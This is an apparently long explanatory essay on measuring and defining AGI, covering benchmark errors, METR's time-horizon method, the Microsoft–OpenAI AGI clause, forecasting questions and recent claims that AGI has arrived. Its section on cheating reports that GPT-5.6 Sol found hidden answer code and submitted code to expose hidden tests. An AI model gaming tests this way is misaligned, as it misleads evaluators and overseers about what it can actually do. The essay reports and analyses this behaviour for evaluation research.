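FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch kept nearly all of them private, which left fewer opportunities for leaks, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12 more. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so checking hundreds of them takes a lot of expert time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the errors were found in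 a review that used AI.

Models are graded on their final answers, so one that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board, so the earlier version had understated the models' mathematical ability.

### How often a system has to succeed

Even on a test without errors, someone has to decide how often a system must succeed before it counts as having the ability. METR's time horizon shows how much this choice matters. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the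 AI's predicted success rate is 50%.

The curve, which METR (2026) explains in a March post on its modelling assumptions, is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate:

t = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

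At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is h × (¼)^(1 ÷ β). Both horizons therefore come from the same two numbers, h and β.

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.85, and the formula gives these results.

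| Required success rate | Task length for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

Someone who can easily check the work and discard failures might care about the first row, while someone who wants to leave the AI unsupervised would care more about the last. But the 4-minute figure in that last row is too unreliable to take literally. In a January post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each approximate length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

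Demanding 100% would be unfair, since people fail too. The March post mentions research suggesting that people fail at even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. METR tried changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The model's occasional failures at easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and a gentle slope takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply.

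The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a handful of the published machine learning problems. METR suspects that these results reflect real skill rather than memorisation, but the horizon still depended heavily on a few tasks.

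The human times are uncertain too. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The March analysis suggests that about one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is at the limit of what the test can reliably measure.

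A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were which could give GPT-5 only those it always gets right.

The horizon applies only to the kinds of work METR tests. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models had trouble interpreting it. An AI with a 16-hour horizon for programming could therefore struggle with a ten-minute task in an unfamiliar program.

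### When a model cheats

In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol often got the right result by exploiting a flaw in the test or using a prohibited method, which METR counts as cheating. In one task, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted work containing code to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness (METR, 2026).

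Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the examiner discards the four cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The choice of how to count cheating greatly changed the time horizon measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
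|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as they have recently, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for deciding whether the model can be trusted with a task, because a client who asks for a working program has no use for one that only passes the tests through a trick. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have solved the problem honestly without the shortcut. Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids guessing, but it left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding flaws in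 software, which is a real and potentially dangerous skill, but a different one from completing the task.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The time horizon was supposed to provide independent evidence, but METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result may depend partly on how clearly the instructions forbade cheating.

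### Which parts count as the system

If an AI looks up an answer on the internet during a test, someone has to decide whether the search engine is part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product. They point out that the human brain also has specialised modules with different functions, and we still test the person as a whole.

The objection that a calculator doesn't make a person more intelligent matters only for some purposes. It matters to a teacher testing mental arithmetic, because the calculator replaces the ability being tested, but not to a business owner who wants correct accounts from an accountant.

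Burnell and colleagues discuss a similar case, a test of memory for historical events. If the AI can search the internet, the test measures how well it searches. They recommend giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures searching instead of memory. To test memory, the examiner has to remove the search engine, even though it belongs in a test of writing history reports.

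The number of attempts causes the same kind of difficulty. A system that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. But someone has to recognise the correct answer among the ten. If the system can do this itself, for example by running its code to see which version works, the higher figure reflects its own ability. If the examiner uses the answer key to pick the best answer, much of the increase comes from the examiner's help.

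The same model might also score differently on a test if it had a different budget. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cost about $30 per ARC-AGI puzzle in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in another. FrontierMath limits each attempt to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and makes the model submit an answer if it reaches 660,000. None of these budgets is the correct one, but readers need to know the budget behind a score to judge whether anyone could afford to use the ability.

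### When a test becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A new programming test may work well at first, because the easiest way to get a high score is to be good at programming. Once companies compete for the top score, they have a reason to look for easier ways to raise it than making their systems better at programming.

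Modern training methods make this easy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If a computer can grade a test, it can also provide the reward. As with ARC's puzzles, a developer can train a model on similar questions without seeing the private ones. METR's January post points out that an automatically graded test will exaggerate real-world ability unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies have built for training. Building such tasks is difficult because those companies have far more money to spend on theirs.

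Goodhart's law can apply even if nobody trains on the test or anything like it. Suppose a company compares five training methods and keeps the one whose model gets the highest score on SWE-bench Verified. It will tend to choose a method that produces models good at fixing small, clearly described bugs in Python programs. A method that produced better judgement about what a customer needs might lose the comparison, and nobody would know that from the published score.

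Several findings suggest that scores on automatically graded tasks exaggerate performance in ordinary work. METR found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged an AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new METR results that include more open-ended tasks. One task was to design tests for AI models. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

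The improvement in programming may still be real. Reinforcement learning may have made models much better at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while doing less for skills that are hard to grade. If so, the programming scores are roughly right, and the mistake is to treat them as a measure of general ability.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Drawing on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures of similar quality. The gap also has causes other than training on test-like tasks. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and don't require knowledge of a particular company, whereas real projects often depend on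 old conversations and on code that only a few employees understand.

Test designers can reduce the effect of Goodhart's law by keeping questions private, replacing them often and having experts judge the results. GDPval already uses private tasks and expert graders, and OpenAI recommends more testing of this kind despite the cost. But even a private test becomes a target if companies see their scores and use them to choose between models, though they would learn more slowly which kinds of training raise the score.

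### What a pass or a fail proves

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The first agents to attempt the Remote Labor Index, for instance, had little of the software that the projects needed. Before METR runs its full set of tasks, it tries each new model on a smaller set, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It later checks whether the model had a large enough budget. Without this work, a low score could mean that the examiner had set up the test badly.

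How much an examiner learns from a pass or a fail depends on how often systems with the ability would pass and how often systems without it would. The table shows two hypothetical tests, and in both the examiner starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system has the ability.

| | Leaked questions | Poor harness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the ability | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of passing without it | 30% | 2% |
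| Probability of the ability after a pass | 75% | 95% |
| Probability of the ability after a fail | 13% | 38% |

Many systems could pass a test from memory if its questions have leaked, so a pass is weak evidence of the ability, but a fail is fairly strong evidence against it. When the harness is poor, a pass is very strong evidence because the system succeeded despite the obstacles, while a fail leaves a lot of doubt about whether the system lacks the ability.

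How much a test result proves also depends on the claim being tested. One genuine success is enough to prove that a system can sometimes fix a particular bug, while a hundred failures might not prove that it can't. The situation is almost reversed for definitions of AGI that require a system to match people at every task in a broad range. A thousand passes still leave many tasks untested, but a system that persistently fails at one required task, under fair conditions and with good tools, doesn't meet the definition. If a definition requires success at only most tasks, one such failure doesn't settle the question, so an examiner needs a good estimate of the overall success rate.

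It is hard to tell whether a system was tested under fair conditions. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. If nobody had tried the second harness, the lower score might have looked like proof of a weakness. An examiner can't try every possible harness, so confidence that a failure shows a lack of ability has to grow gradually, as different teams try to get the system to succeed and can't.

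A machine's pass on an exam designed for humans can mislead in the same way as the vocabulary test described earlier. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains that the machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score could do.

### Many imperfect tests

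Flawed tests can still be useful for comparing models. David Rein of METR told Science News that the benchmarks companies report reveal little about real-world performance but can give reasonable information about how models compare. The correction to FrontierMath supports this view. Backlist reports that the models' rankings stayed broadly the same even though so many problems had errors. A wrong answer key lowers every good model's score, so it may hardly affect which one ranks first.

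The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this idea by combining results from many benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability level and each benchmark a difficulty level, using the values that best reproduce the actual scores. If some models were tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a newer, harder one, their results put the two benchmarks on the same scale. The index can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

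Combining tests also reduces some kinds of error. If 20 benchmarks are each typically wrong by 10 points in unrelated ways, their average will typically be wrong by only about 2 points. This is the best defence of today's benchmarks, and it means a few bad questions are very unlikely to explain the general rise in scores. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the benchmarks share. If most of them consist of clearly described tasks that a computer can grade, and companies train heavily on such tasks, the average will exaggerate ability in other kinds of work just as the separate tests do.

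An index like this can show that models are improving, and roughly how fast, but not when they become generally intelligent. Its numbers have no natural zero. If Epoch added 100 points to every model's capability and to every benchmark's difficulty, the index would predict the same scores. A model's position on the scale alone therefore can't show whether it has reached the human level. To mark that level, Epoch would have to choose a group of people and give them the same tests, and any faults in those tests would affect where the level is set.

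METR's time horizon can also have this problem, even though its units are hours of human work. If METR's estimates of human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice too long. The doubling time would stay the same, so the trend in growth would still be right. But AI would reach a month-long horizon, which METR takes as 167 working hours, one doubling time later than estimated.

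The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. In its January post, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work on a project for that long with a manager's usual feedback or do the whole job alone. METR has no answer, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

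## Definitions used in contracts, forecasts, law and public claims

People sometimes have to decide whether AGI has arrived, whether or not a good test for it exists. Two companies may have agreed that their rights change when AGI arrives, or a forecasting website may have to decide which of its users were right. In such cases, people have usually replaced the concept with something easier to settle, such as a committee's vote, a sum of money or a short list of demonstrations.

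### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI didn't want this access to extend to AGI, so it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition of "AGI" therefore affected which OpenAI technologies Microsoft could use.

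The contract became public years later, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition almost word for word, so it is equally unclear about which work counts and how much of it "most" means.

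VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system the board declared to be AGI. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by applying a definition that reasonable people could read in different ways. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. But the board also had a reason to delay, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and data centres.

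A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the clause's successive versions, including one reported in December 2024 by The Information, a technology news site. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profit its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition applied in addition to the charter's definition, so a program that could only place advertisements would not be AGI, however profitable it was.

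The word "ability" leaves the profit threshold open to dispute, although a profit figure looks more objective than a board's opinion. Suppose a new system earned $2 billion in its first year and OpenAI predicted that it would earn $100 billion over the next fifteen. OpenAI could claim that the system already had the ability, and Microsoft could dispute the prediction. Only profits already earned would settle the argument, and OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

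Profit also depends on much besides intelligence. If a competitor gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits might collapse even though its system was as capable as before. The $100 billion figure came from the limit on investors' returns, not from an estimate of what AGI would earn. The threshold makes sense as a contract term because it protects investors from losing their rights before they receive their returns, but it has little to do with whether a machine is generally intelligent.

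In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure again. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Those research rights would end after 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI.

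This meant OpenAI could no longer end the payments by its own decision. But the announcement didn't name the panel's members or describe a test for them to use. Juries often decide whether a driver was negligent without a formula too, although they can draw on a long history of similar cases, while nobody has ever had to rule on AGI. Two panels of equally good experts could easily have disagreed if one had concentrated on paid work and the other on learning.

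In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they replaced the terms, and OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

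The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, so the conclusion that the AGI clause has ended is an inference. Willison cautiously infers it from the announcement's wording about technology progress. The Verge reached the same conclusion, as did *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report that puts Microsoft's share of revenue at 20%. The inference is very strong for the payments, which now have a fixed end date, but weaker for Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the April summary leaves out.

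| Version | Test for AGI | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Capability |
| OpenAI's account of its board's role | Six board members decide | Procedure |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Financial |
| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Procedure |
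| April 2026 agreement | None announced; fixed dates and a cap on payments | None |

Both chief executives had doubts about the term even while they relied on it. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed companies' claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March 2025, OpenAI had written that it no longer saw AGI as a sudden break, but saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, a contract whose terms change when AGI arrives depends on an arbitrary date. Replacing that trigger with 2030 and 2032 gave both companies dates they could plan around.

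### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasters can't settle the meaning of AGI by negotiation, because their forecasts must eventually be judged right or wrong. For each of its AGI questions, Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, therefore lists what a system must do before the question "resolves", or closes with an answer.

Metaculus' best-known AGI questions are about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" AI system. The weakly general criteria in the table come from an older version of the first question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which used "AGI" for the kind of system later called "weakly general". Except for the programming criterion, the criteria for the first general system come from a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

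| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for typed conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
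| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS with its first answer |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
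| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

A Winograd schema tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The bottle wouldn't go into the bag because it was too wide", "it" is the bottle, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" is the bag.

Both questions require a single "unified" system. For weakly general AI, this means the system should be able to explain, for example, how it solved an exam problem or what it is doing in the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of four separate programs, although customers might not care whether Drexler's collection of specialised services was unified in this sense.

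The weakly general question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it can do everything on the list. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Metaculus therefore also uses a panel, but this panel only has to decide whether a system met four fairly specific conditions.

These conditions also show how quickly a precise test can become outdated. The limits on SAT exams and hours of play were meant for systems that learned each task more or less from scratch. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams and several guides to *Montezuma's Revenge*. It might do all four tasks easily and still break the rule about training data. A developer could remove the exams and train another model, but has little reason to spend millions of dollars to settle a forecasting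 question. The forecast date may therefore depend partly on whether anyone arranges the demonstration, or on how generously the judges read the rules.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 gave a median date of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Both dates were slightly later than in earlier records. Longterm Wiki recorded the date for the first general AI system as September 2032 in March, and a previous copy of Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed April 2028.

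Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a much later date, 2050, for AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Strictly, they predicted when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed, so this definition also relies on a vote.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by then. For a 50% chance, the date must cover 62.5% of the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the cases after 2050 are spread evenly up to 2100, that date is around 2062. This estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to two different questions, but it shows that the 2050 date isn't directly comparable with the Metaculus dates.

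Different definitions alone could produce a gap this wide. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave dates 69 years apart for all tasks and all occupations, and the Metaculus dates are four years apart even though both come from the site's users.

Forecasters can also disagree about the same definition. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market, copies Metaculus's criteria for the first general AI system but has an expected date of 2036. That is about four years later than Metaculus's 2032, a gap about as large as the one between 2028 and 2032. Part of the difference may arise because Metaculus's date is a median, while Manifold's is an expected date, which a small chance of a very late arrival can push back by years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records, gave 2047 and the experts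 gave 2050.

The gap between 2032 and 2050 is the hardest to explain, because both the definition and the forecasters differ. An AI could meet either the institute's definition or the one on Metaculus without meeting the other. An AI that outperformed the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but had no usable robot body could satisfy the institute's definition and fail to build the model car. A good all-round robot that could build the car, pass the exams and hold a conversation might fall far short of the best lawyers. The word "every" also makes the institute's definition very demanding, because AGI would be delayed if AI remained at the 80th percentile in just one occupation.

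Different definitions could therefore explain the whole spread from 2028 to 2050, but these figures aren't enough to establish that they do. Asking the same people all three questions would help settle this. The disagreement would be mostly about definitions if each person's answers were as far apart as the published medians, and mostly about how fast AI will improve if each person gave three similar dates.

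### The US order on "Super Intelligence"

President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. It changed the US government's name for AI but not what the name covers.

The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It doesn't apply to statutes, and agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

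The order defines the new term by referring to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Mondaq's legal analysis *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy used the same definition for the term "artificial intelligence", as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows.

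A spam filter fits the legal definition because it predicts which messages are unwanted, and its decisions affect what appears in someone's inbox. In federal documents it now counts as a form of "Super Intelligence", whereas AI researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. The legal definition doesn't specify a level of ability, a group of people to compare with, or an effect on society. That breadth suits a law meant to cover a whole field of technology, but it means that the government's use of "Super Intelligence" for a system isn't evidence of how capable the system is.

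Trump objected to the impression the word "artificial" makes. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial", he said, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI at a time when 71% of respondents to a poll favoured stricter guardrails. The order refers to the technology's "transformative capabilities", and Trump told reporters that people were calling it "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. A change of that size would meet Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI, but the order's definition would apply to the same systems even if they had no effect on society.

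The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI.

If the new definition is as broad as the old one, little will change except the name. A definition limited to very capable systems would need a threshold, so agencies would face all the testing difficulties described so far, and mistakes would have legal consequences. Mondaq mentions laws on research funding and technical standards that might need amending. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in a funding law with a term that covered only systems better than most experts at most tasks, a small program that finds tumours in scans might lose its eligibility, however useful it was to hospitals. Mondaq also warns that federal terms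 could diverge from those in state laws and international standards, so a company might have to describe the same product in two ways.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of "the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and said "for me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI, named a test for it or said what evidence would be enough to show it had been achieved.

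Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that run such models. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

The AGI Society, which organises a research conference on AGI, compared Astra's published results with many tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Nilsson's employment test, which is about doing the jobs people do, and the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The society concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, and that many of the abilities covered by the proposed tests have not been directly evaluated in Astra. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the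 Lovelace test of originality.

Astra's results are also uneven. It did very well on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test for AI agents. Percentages on different tests can't be compared directly, but these scores don't show uniform mastery.

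A dispute about credit made the claim harder to assess. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society counts this as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not as an ability of Astra's. People can easily credit one product with everything its maker's systems have done.

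Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, answered Huang with a test he had proposed with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The test has ten very different tasks, and Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

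Marcus published his test long before Astra existed, so he couldn't have chosen the tasks to exclude it. ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence about learning video games, and Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof gives some about checking mathematics. Even if Astra passed both tasks, it would need six more to reach the required eight out of ten. But some of the tasks are far beyond ordinary people, such as making a Nobel-worthy discovery or writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay or a Pulitzer-worthy book. Probably no living person could do eight of the ten, so failing the test wouldn't show that Astra was less generally intelligent than a person.

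### The case that AGI came earlier

Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra's release, that AI was already generally intelligent. They reason that we consider a surgeon generally intelligent even if she speaks only English and can't repair a boiler, because general intelligence means being competent at many things, not everything. In their view, it would be unfair to require a machine to be perfect, to have a body or to have a mind that works like ours.

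We cannot observe another person's mind directly, so we infer their intelligence from what they say and do across many subjects. Leading AI systems can hold a conversation, solve difficult mathematics problems, write programs and discuss literature. Chen and colleagues conclude that if this range of behaviour would convince us that a person is intelligent, it should also convince us that a machine is.

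This is a good objection to definitions that hardly anyone could meet, such as full marks in all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. A definition of human-level intelligence that excludes most humans needs some other justification.

Critics can accept all this and still deny that the surgeon and the AI are alike, because the surgeon can take a course in boiler repair and remember it next year. An AI that retains nothing from one day to the next may never fill the gaps in its abilities without its developer's help. Reynolds's objection about memory is similar, as is Bach's complaint that AI needs to read the whole internet first.

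People with severe amnesia complicate the objection. Some can form almost no new memories but still reason well, converse normally and do well on intelligence tests, and it would be wrong to say they had lost their general intelligence. But most of them couldn't hold an ordinary job without a lot of help. The comparison therefore supports Chen and colleagues if AGI is defined by intelligence, and counts against them if it is defined by the ability to do most economically valuable work.

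Mitchell's warning about exams also applies to conversation. Chen and colleagues would therefore need to show that broad conversation indicates other abilities as reliably in AI as it does in people. Testing those abilities directly would answer the objection, at least for the abilities tested.

Much of the disagreement is about whether "general" refers to the range of things a system can already do or to its ability to learn the things it can't. There is a very strong case that today's systems are general in the first sense, but it is much less certain that they are in the second, because most tests measure learning over minutes or hours.

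### What each definition implies about Astra

The table applies the main definitions to Astra. "Untested" means that there appears to be no published result covering everything the definition requires.

| Definition | What it requires | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| US legal definition of AI, now also of "Super Intelligence" | Predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | Meets it, as a spam filter does |
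| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence, judged as we judge people | Meets it if earlier models did |
| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a person in conversation | Untested; evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Legg and Hutter | High reward across all computable environments | No verdict possible, because the score is uncomputable and has no threshold |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not established; excellent results on short games |
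| Levels of AGI, Competent level | At least the median skilled adult at most of a wide range of tasks | Untested; no agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten abilities | Untested; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Untested as a whole |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Untested |
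| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tasks, with limits on training data and practice | Untested as a set |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Four tasks, including assembling a model car | Untested as a set; needs a robot |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperforming the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Untested |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten tasks | Not established |
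| Transformative AI (Karnofsky's rough definition) | A change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not yet observed, and no test of Astra could settle it |

Older systems also met every definition that Astra clearly or probably meets. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI existed by February 2026, and if Agüera y Arcas is right, it existed several years before that. Neither view supports the claim that it arrived in September. To date its arrival to Astra's release, Brockman and Huang would need a definition that Astra meets and that summer's models did not. A definition based on learning efficiency is the most promising candidate, because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was at least twice the best score from July. But the ARC Prize Foundation declined to conclude that Astra is AGI.

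The last row requires a different kind of evidence. Astra had been available to selected customers for about a week when the AGI Society published its comparison, and nine-tenths of the executives in the survey described earlier had seen no effect of AI on their firms' productivity. Astra could still turn out to be transformative, because its effects could come much later. Brockman's remark about how people may look back on this period is closer to a claim about those effects than to a claim about test scores. If he is right, historians will be able to say so in a few decades, and they may care little about which of the other definitions Astra met.

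## What a measurable criterion would have to specify

Most of the definitions applied to Astra did not settle whether it qualifies. Sometimes nobody has run the tests, but many definitions also omit details an examiner needs, such as which tasks count or how much the system may cost. Adding these details changes the definition, so examiners need a way to judge whether the new version is better.

### Replacing a vague term with an exact one

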